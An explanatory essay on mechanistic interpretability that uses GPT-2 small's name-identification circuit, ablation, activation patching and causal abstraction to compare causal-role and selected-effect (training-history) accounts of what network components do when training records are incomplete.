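# Attributing functions to components of trained neural networks when the training history is incomplete

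## Network components, training records and the word "function"

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain how a neural network works by studying its parts. Researchers examine a network after training, pick out a part and say what it does, for example that it detects repeated names or copies a word to the end of the sentence. Training produced these parts, without anyone designing them, by adjusting numbers, often a million times or more. For most networks, outsiders have only fragments of the training record. How much the missing record matters depends on what "does" means, and researchers use the word in more than one way.

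### A network and its parts

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. An input enters as a list of numbers, each layer combines the numbers it receives according to its weights, and the last layer gives the output. The intermediate results are called activations. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations are recomputed for each input.

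A much-studied example comes from GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for coming next, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time and gave the right name an average probability of 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the task again, partly because the answer is a single token and partly because the results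 can be compared with earlier findings.

GPT-2 small has twelve layers with twelve attention heads in each. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it computes a set of attention weights over that token and the ones before it, then copies some information from the positions where the weights are high. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each head as working independently and adding its result to a running total, the residual stream, from which later layers read. A neuron is a smaller unit in the other half of each layer. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs one number.

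Researchers also attribute functions to directions and circuits, which the architecture does not mark out. At each token the residual stream is a list of hundreds of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. A direction in this activation space is a fixed way of weighting those numbers. GPT-2 small has a direction for "Mary", and the further the final activation lies along it, the higher the logit for "Mary". A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one task. The circuit that Wang and colleagues propose for the name task contains 26 heads in seven classes, and its main path has three steps. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend mostly to the first "John" and signal that the token has occurred before. S-Inhibition Heads carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the Name Mover Heads attend less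 to "John". The Name Mover Heads then copy the remaining name.

It is not obvious which of these units should be assigned a function. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons and single attention heads respond to several unrelated things, and that whole layers are too coarse. It is therefore best to use "component" broadly, for any part of a network to which someone ascribes a function.

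### Training

Training starts from random weights and repeats one small step. The training program takes a batch of text, runs the model on it and computes the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted. For a single token the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.49 for "Mary" means a loss of about 0.71; a probability of 0.9 means about 0.11. The program then computes the gradient, which states for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, and changes all the weights at once:

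new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

In gradient descent, a weight of 0.30 with a gradient of 2 and a step size of 0.01 becomes 0.28, and the next batch of data produces another update. Developers mostly use variants of this rule that keep running averages of earlier gradients, so the next update depends on those averages (the optimizer state) as well as on the current weights and data.

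The random seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce networks that perform about equally well but differ internally. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite work in which even high-level findings changed with the seed, and point out that anyone who averages over seeds has already decided that seed-specific detail is noise.

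Large models go through several stages of training. Pretraining, the main run, teaches the model to predict text. Post-training is any training after that, for instance on instructions or human preferences. GPT-2 small had only pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed record of a recent case. It describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of selected material with more mathematics and code, then 50 or 100 billion tokens to extend the length of text the model can handle. Post-training used example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check. The larger model's run also included restarts after crashes, and at one stage the team trained two copies in parallel and merged them.

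### What a complete record would contain

A complete training history would let someone replay the run and stop it at any step. It would need to include the initial weights, the training data in the order they were used, the settings, and the weights after each update. A copy of the weights saved at one step is called a checkpoint.

| Part of the history | Usual state |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Public wherever the weights are public |
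| Training code and exact settings | Public for fully open models, otherwise mostly private |
| Training data | Approximate size often public; contents and order mostly private |
| Seed and initial weights | Mostly private, though some open projects release a checkpoint from step 0 |
| Weights during training | Checkpoints at intervals, public for a few model families; no copy of most steps |
| Optimizer state | Missing from checkpoints that hold weights only |
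| Crashes, restarts, merges, manual changes | Internal logs, mostly private |

Developers readily publish an outline of how a model was trained. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documents of 41 language-model releases against 24 requirements about pretraining. All 41 named their training stages, and 37 gave the size of their data. Of the 27 releases that offered weights but little else, none provided training code or data that an outsider could reconstruct, and the group met 5.19 requirements on average. The 14 open-source releases met 16.07 on average, but part of this gap arises because access to code and data also determined how releases were grouped. Newer releases are not reliably better documented. The report on Meta's first Llama model listed named data sources with their proportions, but the reports on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 have no equivalent list.

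The companies behind the most widely used models disclose little about how they trained them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators. The average score was about 40, and training data and training compute were among the topics developers disclosed least about.

Even an extensive release may not establish how a network was actually trained. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) comes with public weights and code, but it says the production history is in internal logs, checkpoints and session records. These contain detail that the code cannot express, since code shows only what a run could have been. The documentation for *Foundation Model Driven Optical Flow* (2026), a vision model, says that only a run's saved arguments can establish that a given checkpoint used every setting in the released scripts. Its named checkpoints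 contain only weights, while a separate file for the latest state also includes the optimizer's. By contrast, 48 of the training runs in *Physics of Language Models* (2026) have public recipes and results but no public weights, so anyone who wants to examine those networks has to train them again.

Training records are incomplete partly because developers save checkpoints at intervals, not at every step. The first pretraining stage of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model lasted about 1.4 million steps, according to *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), which examined 20 checkpoints from it. At two bytes per weight, one copy of the model takes 14 gigabytes, so saving every step would take roughly 20 petabytes. Whatever happened between two checkpoints is lost unless somebody can rerun that stretch exactly. GPT-2 small has almost no public training history, although researchers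 have described its parts in detail. OpenAI released the finished weights but neither the training text nor intermediate checkpoints.

### Three senses of "function"

In mathematics a function is a rule that assigns an output to each input, and every component of a network has one. Elhage and colleagues write out the rule for an attention head. If xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, the head adds to position i the sum

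Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ M xⱼ

Here Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from position i to position j, which the head computes from x, and M is a product of two learned matrices. A determines where the head copies information from, and M determines what it copies. Names and sentences do not appear in the formula, and an untrained head with random weights computes a rule of the same form. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) makes the corresponding point about whole models, that one could describe a language model completely as a single composite function without explaining its behaviour in a particular context.

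Asking what a part does usually means asking what it contributes to something the whole can do, which philosophers call its causal-role function. This function is relative to a particular capacity of the whole and can change when a different capacity is considered. Induction heads, for example, got their name from earlier work on repeated sequences. When a text contains A followed by B and then A again, these heads raise the probability of B. Wang and colleagues also found induction heads in the name circuit, but there their output points to the position of the first "John". The evidence for such claims comes from interventions on the finished network, chiefly ablation, which removes a component's contribution, and activation patching, which substitutes its activation from another input.

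A component's function can also mean what it is there to do. A heart is there to pump blood, not to make the thumping noise that doctors find useful. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) explains this difference through history, as is common among philosophers of biology. On this account, the heart's function is to pump because natural selection favoured pumping. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies the idea to language models, where the function of a configuration of weights depends on its part in reducing the loss during training. This is usually called a selected-effect function, and whether a claim about one is true depends on the past. Two networks with identical weights have components with the same mappings and contributions, but those components could still have different selected-effect functions if the weights came about in different ways.

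*Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) distinguishes a network's origin from its purpose. It borrows Aristotle's four causes to separate the network's architecture, its algorithm, the optimization process that produced it and the task it solves. The study then leaves out the optimization process. It works with neural activity and responses to unexpected inputs because experimenters could in principle measure both in a brain.

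The differences show up in a single sentence, such as "This head detects repeated names," said of one of the Duplicate Token Heads in GPT-2 small.

The sentence is too narrow as a description of the head's mapping. Wang and colleagues ran these heads on sequences of random tokens, and the heads still attended strongly to an earlier copy of the current token. "Repeated tokens" would be more accurate, though even that is not fully established. The paper lists further checks on the heads' weight matrices that Wang and colleagues left out for lack of time, including whether the matrices actually detect matching tokens.

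The sentence is more defensible as a claim about the head's contribution to the name task. The repeated token in the task's sentences is always a name, and detecting the repetition helps the model avoid that name. The model's preference for the right name fell sharply when the researchers replaced the output of the Duplicate Token Heads and induction heads with output from sentences where the position information differed. Using output from sentences with a different repeated name in the same positions made little difference. So these heads pass on the position of the repetition and very little about which name is repeated. The experiment used sentences built from fifteen templates and tested both groups of heads together.

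The sentence makes a much stronger claim if it is about what the head is for. It is then true only if detecting repeated names helps explain why training produced or kept the head. Ordinary text repeats tokens in lists, quotations and computer code as well as in stories about Mary and John. If those other repetitions drove the updates that shaped the head, its detection of repeated names is a by-product. The sentence would then be false as a claim about what the head is for, even if it correctly describes what the head contributes to the name task. A head could also arise because of names and no longer affect how the model handles them. Experiments on the finished GPT-2 small do not by themselves distinguish these histories.

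Researchers seldom specify which reading they mean. Sharkey and colleagues write that the field "aims to describe the function of different network components", and since they define understanding as knowledge that helps predict or control a network's behaviour, they appear to mean contribution. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) uses both readings. To assess whether a network fulfils its "teleological function", it recommends breaking the network into components and studying their contributions. A suggestion by Wang and colleagues is harder to classify. Some heads in their circuit push against the correct name, and the researchers speculate that these heads might help the model hedge and so avoid a high loss when it is wrong. This could be a conjecture about a present effect, which an experiment on the finished network can test, or about why training left such heads in place.

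Biderman and colleagues distinguish why a model did something on a given input from why it developed the behaviour at all, and they object that most mechanistic work neglects the second question. Their example of a doubtful claim is "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects". They argue that if other neurons do this job under another seed or at a later checkpoint, the claim describes a detail of one network and misses the stable phenomenon. A researcher who only wanted to know what neuron 347 contributes in this network could accept that argument and keep the claim. Which sense of "function", then, do researchers intend in interpretability claims, and what evidence does a claim in that sense need?

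## Function as what a component does in the finished network

On the causal-role view, a component's function is what it contributes to something the whole network can do. Anyone with the finished weights can investigate that, even if the training record is missing. *Teleological Functions* (2021) makes a similar point about neuroscience, arguing that the notion of function should exclude selection history because neuroscientists typically don't know that history and may be unable to discover it. The article defends a related view, which ties functions to an organism's goals. Ease of investigation is a weak reason to adopt a definition, though, and a better reason comes from asking what functions explain.

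### Cummins's analysis

*Functional Analysis* (Cummins 1975) argues that scientists cite a part's function to explain what the whole system can do. For example, the heart's pumping explains circulation. Most philosophers who wrote about functions in the early 1970s assumed instead that stating a part's function explains why the part is there. Cummins rejected this assumption because other things besides hearts can circulate blood, as artificial pumps have done in living animals. The need for circulation therefore does not explain why vertebrates have hearts. A part can also have a function without being indispensable, as when a left kidney removes waste from the blood even though the right one could manage alone.

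In slightly simplified form, his definition is this. A part x of a system S has the function of doing F, relative to an analysis A of S's capacity to do G, if and only if:

1. x is capable of doing F in S, and
2. A adequately explains how S can do G, in part by citing x's capacity to do F.

For the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for GPT-2 small, S is the model, G is scoring the indirect object above the other name, and A is their three-step account of how the heads do this. If x is one of the Duplicate Token Heads, F is signalling that the current token has occurred before.

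The words "relative to an analysis" mean that a part has a function only with respect to what the analysis explains. Cummins compares a system to an assembly line that makes several products. A worker's skill may be essential for one product and irrelevant to another, so the worker's function depends on which product's assembly the analysis explains. Similarly, induction heads can have one function in continuing a repeated sequence and another in the name task.

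Clause 1 concerns what the part can do, which may be more than it is currently doing. A Duplicate Token Head, for example, keeps its capacity while the model reads a sentence without repetitions. But the head must have this capacity in this network, with the inputs it actually receives from earlier layers.

Under clause 2, every function claim depends on a larger explanation. Suppose GPT-2 small found the right name without using the repetition signal. The head might still detect repetitions, but detecting them would not be its function relative to the name task.

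Neither clause refers to how the part came to be there. Cummins imagines a stone fragment that fell onto a mosaic when an ancient building collapsed and that local people have used as a sundial for centuries. The stone's function is to tell the time, although nobody put it there for that purpose.

Later philosophers made this analysis part of a general account of scientific explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* lists Cummins among the early sources of the "new mechanical philosophy", which studies how scientists explain things by describing mechanisms. Craver's *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy* (2001) describes a mechanism as parts and activities organized so that they regularly lead from certain starting conditions to a certain result. A part's role is its place in that organization. According to Garson's *The Functional Sense of Mechanism*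 (2013), William Bechtel and Robert Richardson similarly define a part's function by what it contributes, along with the other parts, to the behaviour of the whole.

Craver wanted to say more precisely what "organization" means. Cummins had offered three signs of a worthwhile analysis: the capacities of the parts are simpler than the capacity of the whole, they differ from it in kind, and the parts work together in a complex way. Craver regards these as symptoms of a good explanation that don't specify what makes it good. He contrasts the circulatory system with a glass of gin. The volume of the gin is the sum of the volumes of its portions, and stirring doesn't change it. In the circulatory system, a heart and a kidney cannot trade places, and the order and timing of what each organ does matter.

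The name circuit has both additive and organized parts. Several Name Mover Heads add to the score of the right name, so their direct contributions roughly sum. The circuit's main path is organized in Craver's sense because each step uses the result of the one before and the model could not run the steps in reverse.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that interpretability researchers are looking for mechanistic explanations of the kind Craver and Bechtel describe. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in their survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, similarly describe the field's aim as understanding how models arrive at their behaviour through "the functional roles of their components".

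### Ablation and activation patching

Finding that a component contains some information doesn't show that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, imagine someone throwing block letters into a pond. With the right equipment, an observer might work out the word they spell from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with the word. Similarly, a probe is a small classifier trained to predict some feature of the input from a network's activations, and it may succeed even if the network never uses that feature. To find out whether a component affects what the network does, researchers have to change the component and see what happens.

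The simplest way is ablation. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, and mean ablation sets it to the average over many inputs, while the rest of the network runs as usual. Suppose a model scores "Mary" 3 logits above "John", and only 1 logit above after a researcher ablates a head. The head then has an effect of 2 logits on this sentence. Mueller and colleagues give the general form of this measure, which statisticians call the indirect effect:

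indirect effect = score in the normal run − score with the component changed

The result of an ablation depends on the value that replaces the component's output. Zero may be far from anything the component produces on real text, so using it can disrupt later layers in ways that reveal little about what the component normally does. An average avoids some of this disruption, but the researcher has to choose which texts to average over. Mueller and colleagues treat zeros, averages and values from other inputs as distinct operations that pick out different kinds of components. A gap in the training record can matter slightly here, because a researcher who wants GPT-2 small's average activation over its unreleased training text has to use a substitute text.

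Ablation also works less well when a network spreads information over many components. As Millière and Buckner point out, switching off a neuron that responds to several features disturbs all of them at once. Researchers have known since the early days of the field that random damage tends to make a network's performance decline gradually.

Activation patching is more selective, because the replacement activation comes from an input that usually differs in only one respect. Millière and Buckner illustrate it with two prompts about capitals. The researcher first runs the model on "The capital of France is" and stores the activations from this clean run. The researcher then runs the model on "The capital of Germany is". Researchers often call this second run the corrupted run, even when nothing is wrong with the prompt, as here. The researcher then repeats the Germany run but gives one component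 its stored activation from the France run. If "Paris" becomes more likely, the component carries something that affects which capital the model names.

To compare components, researchers often put the result on a common scale:

normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the score is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Berlin", and it is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The normalised effect is then (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.75, meaning that the patch restores three quarters of the difference in score between the clean and corrupted runs. The model makes "Paris" about 20 times as likely as "Berlin" in the clean run and about 7.4 times as likely in the patched run. In the corrupted run, "Berlin" is about 2.7 times as likely as "Paris".

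A normalised effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean score. The effect can also fall outside this range. For example, a patch that lowered the score to −2 would have an effect of −0.25. The effects of different components need not add up to 1, because components interact. An ablation can also understate a component's part in a task when later components compensate for its loss.

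Patching shows only the effect of what differs between the two prompts. A head that detects requests for a capital city, for example, would do the same thing for France and Germany, so patching it would have no effect, although ablating it might ruin both answers. The patching experiment tests how the model picks Paris over Berlin, while ablation is closer to a test of how it names a capital at all. In Cummins's terms these are different capacities, and a head can have a function relative to one and none relative to the other.

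### Testing a hypothesised algorithm

A component with a normalised effect of 0.75 matters to the answer, but researchers can't tell from this figure what the component contributes. In the capitals example, it could carry the name of the country, the name of the city or something correlated with both. Clause 2 of Cummins's definition requires an analysis of how the system performs the task, and researchers need a way to test that analysis.

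Causal abstraction is a mathematical framework for describing what components do in a finished network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats both the network and a proposed algorithm with far fewer variables as causal models, in which some variables determine others. An alignment pairs each variable of the algorithm with a set of neurons, or with directions in activation space. The algorithm is a correct simplification of the network if matching changes to the two always have matching results.

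The changes are mostly interchange interventions. The researcher runs the network on a base input, but gives the chosen components the values they would have on a source input. This is the same operation on the network as activation patching, but the researcher also makes the corresponding swap in the algorithm to get a definite prediction of what the network should output.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task about shapes. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm has three steps:

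1. Check whether the first pair matches, and call the result Y₁.
2. Check whether the second pair matches, and call the result Y₂.
3. Answer True if Y₁ and Y₂ are the same, and False otherwise.

Suppose the base input is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. The first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is False. The source input is square, pentagon, triangle, triangle. Only the second pair matches, so the answer is again False. If the algorithm runs on the base input but takes Y₂ from the source, both results are "match" and the answer becomes True. If the network works the same way, moving the activations aligned with Y₂ from the source run into the base run should also change its answer to True. This is a demanding test because neither input alone would lead the network to answer True.

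Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and the source are always the same input, it measures only how often the two agree on ordinary inputs. An algorithm can therefore agree with a network on every ordinary input and still fail the test. A lookup table that lists the right answer for every set of four shapes has no step corresponding to Y₂, so it can't be used to predict the result of that swap.

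Geiger and colleagues first set the weights of a small network by hand so that it would follow the three steps. Four neurons in its first hidden layer correspond to Y₁ and four others to Y₂. Three shapes in four places give 81 possible inputs, and therefore 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 of a base with two. The network and the algorithm agreed on all of them.

They also discuss a network of the same design that learned the task by training. Inspecting its weights does not show whether it follows the algorithm. But in earlier work, members of the group had found a rotation of its hidden activations, in effect a new set of axes, under which the algorithm is a correct simplification of the network. The parts of the trained network that correspond to Y₁ and Y₂ are therefore directions that span multiple neurons.

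This comes close to what Cummins asks for. The algorithm is the analysis A, the alignment specifies which part does what, and the swaps test whether the analysis is adequate. A high score does not rule out other algorithms that would do as well, and researchers disagree about how far experiments can narrow the choice.

### Two networks with the same weights

Training produced one of those shape networks, and people wrote the other. Both have parts that check whether the first pair matches, although their weights differ. Suppose the weights had been identical.

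A network's architecture and weights determine its activations and output on every input. They also determine what happens downstream when a researcher replaces an activation. So if two networks have the same architecture and weights, no input, ablation or patch can produce a difference between them. Corresponding parts have the same capacities, and any analysis that explains one network's capacities also explains the other's. By Cummins's definition, these parts therefore have the same function, even if training produced one network's weights and a person entered the other's by hand.

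In a thought experiment that the philosopher Donald Davidson made famous in 1987, lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, the tree's molecules form an exact copy of Davidson. The copy, Swampman, walks and talks like Davidson but has no past. Swampman's heart pumps blood as well as Davidson's did, so on the causal-role view it has the same function.

A hand-written network is less far-fetched than the lightning example. GPT-2 small is a transformer, and Millière and Buckner mention a programming language, RASP, whose programs can be compiled into a transformer's weights. Nobody can currently write GPT-2 small this way, and a random number generator has a negligible chance of producing its weights, but the argument only requires the case to be possible.

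If the argument is sound, losing the training record does not prevent researchers from finding a component's causal-role function. Old checkpoints might help a researcher guess what an attention head does, and could save a lot of work, but whether the guess is right depends on the finished weights.

Those who tie function to history can accept all of this and still reject the conclusion. Conley (2023), in *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction*, sets out their usual reply, which is that Cummins explains what it is to perform a function but not what it is to have one. A laptop that slips out of a bag and holds a door open performs the function of a doorstop, but stopping doors is not its function. On this view, a head in the chance-made network performs the function of detecting repeated tokens without having it. The matching head in the trained network does have that function if training kept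 the head because it detected repetitions. The historical side adds that a part can have a function it cannot perform, as a diseased heart does, which clause 1 seems to exclude.

Davidson himself thought that Swampman would not mean anything by its words, because it had never learned them, and this fits the historical view. He was writing about thought and language, and the same rule need not apply to hearts and attention heads. Still, the example does not automatically favour the view that only present abilities matter.

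The identical-weights argument shows that the parts of the two networks do the same things. It cannot refute the historical view, because concluding that the parts have the same function requires already accepting that a part's function is something it does now. The argument does establish that, when a network's weights are known, its history adds nothing to predictions about how it will respond to a given input or intervention. The causal-role view therefore has the better case for claims meant to support such predictions.

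Cummins's sundial example only partly counts against the historical view. Nobody put the stone there to tell the time, so a thing's function need not explain its presence. But people have used the stone as a clock for centuries, and Cummins accepts that regular use may give a thing a function. Because the stone has this history of use, the example does not show that a thing with no past could have a function.

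Cummins's broader claim, that functions never explain why natural parts exist, can also be challenged. He argued that an animal has a certain organ because its genes specify one, and that mutations change genes without regard to what the organ does, so natural selection affects only how many animals carry the genes. Ron McClamrock replies in *Functional Analysis and Etiology* that what a structure does can help explain why it is present, even in evolved organisms. Even if Cummins is right about biology, his argument does not transfer directly to networks, because in gradient descent the size and direction of each weight change depend on how that weight affects the loss.

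Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, disputes Cummins in his own area, the explanation of how bodies and brains work. She argues that physiologists use two notions of function in such explanations, a minimal notion and a notion of normal or proper function, and that neither is the one Cummins defined. She also argues that proper functions can help explain how a body operates even if they depend on past selection and so have no causal power of their own.

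### Too many functions

A different objection to the causal-role view is that almost any effect would count as a function under it. The usual example is the thumping sound of the heart.

Part of the answer is that the chosen capacity limits which effects count as functions. An explanation of how oxygen reaches the muscles has to mention the heart's pumping but not its sound, so the sound is not a function relative to that capacity. The same applies to networks. A probe might be able to read sentence length from a head's output, but signalling sentence length is not part of the head's function in the name task unless it helps explain how the model chooses the right name.

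But a critic can choose another capacity. Cummins himself gives the example of the noise made by the circulatory system. Every part adds a sound, and the heart makes the noise throb. This account is true and has the form of an analysis, but Cummins answers that it explains very little. The parts' capacity to make sounds is hardly simpler than the system's capacity to make the combined noise, the two capacities are of the same kind, and the parts need almost no organization to produce that noise. Talk of functions has little point in such a case. He concedes that this is a matter of degree, with no sharp line between worthwhile analyses and idle ones.

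Garson thinks the answer deals with trivial cases and misses the serious ones. In myasthenia gravis, the immune system disrupts receptors in the muscles, which can cause paralysis. The process is complex enough to pass Cummins's test. If medical researchers chose paralysis as the capacity to explain, the causal-role view would let them say that the receptors have the function of causing it. Garson finds this unacceptable, because the receptors are there to contract muscles, and paralysis happens when something stops them from doing so. He grants that once researchers have chosen a function for the whole system, there are real limits on the functions of its parts, but he objects that nothing limits which function they choose for the whole.

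Craver accepts that consequence. In *Functions and Mechanisms* he defends what he calls a perspectivalist view, which Garson summarizes as making the function of a whole system relative to the researchers who study it. There can then be mechanisms for heart disease or drug addiction as well as for circulation. Dewhurst and Isaac (2020) argue in *Mechanism Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* that someone who holds this view cannot also be a realist about the hierarchy of mechanisms within mechanisms, because mechanists use functions to decide where one mechanism ends and another begins.

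Williams and colleagues accept a similar conclusion about neural networks. They doubt that there is one true way of dividing a network into parts, as some interpretability researchers hope, and would judge a division by how well it supports explanation, prediction and control for a given purpose. Once the researcher has fixed a capacity, a set of inputs and a way of dividing the network, it is still a matter of fact which parts contribute to that capacity and how.

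The freedom to choose which capacity to analyze is often useful in interpretability, because researchers need to explain failures as well as successes. An engineer studying why GPT-2 small sometimes picks the wrong name could say that, relative to an analysis of these mistakes, some attention heads have the function of lowering the correct name's score. That claim could be true, and could help the engineer remove the mistakes, even if training kept the heads for a different reason.

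## Function as what training kept a component for

On the historical view, the heads in GPT-2 small that lower the correct name's score have that function only if lowering it helps explain why training produced or kept them. The best argument for this view is that people who say what eyes or screwdrivers are for seem to be explaining why those things exist, and Cummins's analysis leaves that explanation out. The shade a boulder casts, by contrast, does not explain why the boulder is there.

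### From Wright's formula to selected effects

The philosopher Larry Wright gave the idea its first developed defence in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the formula from his 1976 book. In it, the function of X is Z if and only if:

1. Z is a consequence of X's being there, and
2. X is there because it does Z.

Clause 2 distinguishes a thing's function from its other effects. A heart's thumping satisfies clause 1, but thumping is not why animals have hearts. Wright wanted the formula to cover tools as well as organs, and to suit creationists as well as Darwinians, so he left open what kind of process links the effect to the thing's presence.

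This makes the formula too permissive. Suppose a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops his hand from opening. His grip lets electricity through his body and persists because it does, so by the formula, letting electricity through is the function of his grip. Wright later conceded the point and added that the effect must be beneficial in some way. Clause 1 is also a problem, because a stopped heart does not pump, yet pumping still seems to be its function.

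Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander dropped clause 1 of Wright's definition and replaced his open "because" with selection. In Neander's 1991 definition for physiology, an organ's proper function is what earlier organs of its type did that helped the animal's ancestors survive and reproduce, and so led natural selection to favour the genes behind the organ. An organ can therefore have a function that it doesn't currently perform.

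A version for neural networks might go as follows. A component has the selected-effect function of doing F if and only if:

1. the component did F at some point in training,
2. doing F lowered the loss, and
3. the component has its present form because doing F lowered the loss.

This view assumes that training is enough like natural selection to give components functions, which not everyone accepts. But philosophers who hold the historical view have long allowed that processes other than evolution can give things functions. Millikan includes the spread of cultural items, David Papineau includes learning, and Fred Dretske includes conditioning. Garson argues that a process can select things by keeping some and discarding others, even if it never copies them. His examples include the developing brain, which makes more synapses than it needs and then eliminates many of them.

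Clause 3 is necessary because many things persist without being useful. *Biological functions are causes, not effects* (García-Valdecasas and Deacon, 2024) gives the example of the red colour of heart muscle. Animals inherit the colour as reliably as the pumping, but natural selection never favoured hearts for being red. The example counts against "bare" theories, which treat anything that organisms pass on as functional, but not against theories that base function on what selection favoured a part for. Persistence is even weaker evidence of function in a network, because an ordinary network keeps every unit whether it uses it or not, as *The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks* (Jin and Li, 2026) points out. The historical question is therefore why a component has the weights it has.

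Another choice is how far back to look. Penguin flippers descend from wings that selection favoured for flight, but flippers are not for flying. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore proposed "modern history" versions of the theory, in which only recent selection counts, including selection that merely removes harmful mutations. Applied to networks, these versions would make the last part of the training record the most important.

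Critics have also called the theory circular, because it assigns a part to a type by its function and derives that function from the type's history. Neander and Alexander Rosenberg reply that biologists can first trace the part's line of descent and then mark where selection for a given effect began and ended. Tracing descent is easy for an attention head, which occupies the same place in the architecture at every checkpoint. A direction in activation space has no such fixed place, so a researcher would need another way to decide which direction at step 10,000 was the ancestor of one in the finished model.

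### Malfunction and misrepresentation

The historical view provides a standard that a part can fail to meet. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even if it is malfunctioning and can't secrete any. Philosophers call this standard "normative", but they usually mean only that it separates working properly from malfunctioning, not that it implies anything about what people ought to do. Under Cummins's definition, by contrast, a part that can't do F doesn't have the function of doing F.

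Suppose that original training shaped one of GPT-2 small's Duplicate Token Heads because it detected repeated tokens. A company then trains the model further on legal contracts, which unintentionally causes the head to stop detecting repeated tokens. On the selected-effect account, the head now malfunctions, at least until further training gives it a different function. On the causal-role account, it has only lost a function. People who hold different accounts can therefore agree about every activation in the model and still disagree about whether the head is malfunctioning.

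Some defenders of causal-role functions answer that biology doesn't need a notion of malfunction. Others, including Craver, treat abnormal functioning as statistically unusual, so a heart that doesn't pump is abnormal because nearly all other hearts do. The statistical answer is harder to apply to networks, because there is only one GPT-2 small. A researcher could compare an attention head with itself on other inputs, or with heads in models trained from other seeds, but neither is clearly equivalent to comparing a heart with others in its species.

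Misrepresentation is a similar failure in parts that carry information. Imagine someone sees crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. On a crude causal theory, a mental state represents whatever causes it. The state that the paper triggered would then represent cats or crumpled paper, and the person would have made no mistake. Dretske proposed instead that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. If learning recruited the state because it indicated cats, it misrepresents the paper as a cat.

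An interpretability researcher might find a neuron that responds strongly to text about cats and occasionally to text about foxes. It could be a cat detector that makes mistakes, or an accurate detector of cats and foxes. A list of its activations doesn't settle which. On the historical view, the answer depends on how training shaped the neuron. If responding to cats lowered the loss and responding to foxes never did, the neuron is a cat detector and its responses to foxes are errors.

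History doesn't always settle a component's function. Dretske discusses ocean bacteria whose tiny internal magnets guide them down towards sediment with little oxygen. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them upwards to their death. In that case, the internal magnets misrepresented the bacteria's surroundings if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection favoured both effects, because the magnets indicated low oxygen by indicating the field, so even a complete evolutionary record might not settle which is the function. Similarly, a complete training record could show that a neuron's response to cats lowered the loss and still leave open whether the neuron is for detecting cats or for detecting the words that usually appear near "cat".

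### Functions of whole models

Philosophers who apply the historical view to language models have mostly given functions to whole models. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how a model that has processed only text could have internal states that are about the world. They argue that such states need the right kind of history and a causal connection to what they represent, possibly an indirect one through human writing. Their first example of the role of history is a component of the brain. Neurons in the visual area V1 fire when an edge is in view, and natural selection favoured them for this, so a V1 neuron that fires when there is no edge misrepresents the scene.

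Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss the functions of a language model as a whole. Its proximate function is to predict the next token, which it can do well or badly regardless of facts outside the text. Its ultimate functions are the broader goals it achieves by predicting tokens, such as stating facts correctly. They argue that a model can acquire an ultimate function through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this form of post-training, people rank the model's answers, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and the training program adjusts the model to produce answers that the second network scores highly. If people prefer true answers, truth helps to shape the model, and a false answer is a failure even if it is the most probable text.

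Coelho Mollo and Millière think that worked examples in a prompt can give a model a temporary function without changing its weights. A mechanism can have a function even if it doesn't often succeed at it. Prey animals, for instance, often mistake harmless things for predators because a false alarm harms them less than a missed attack.

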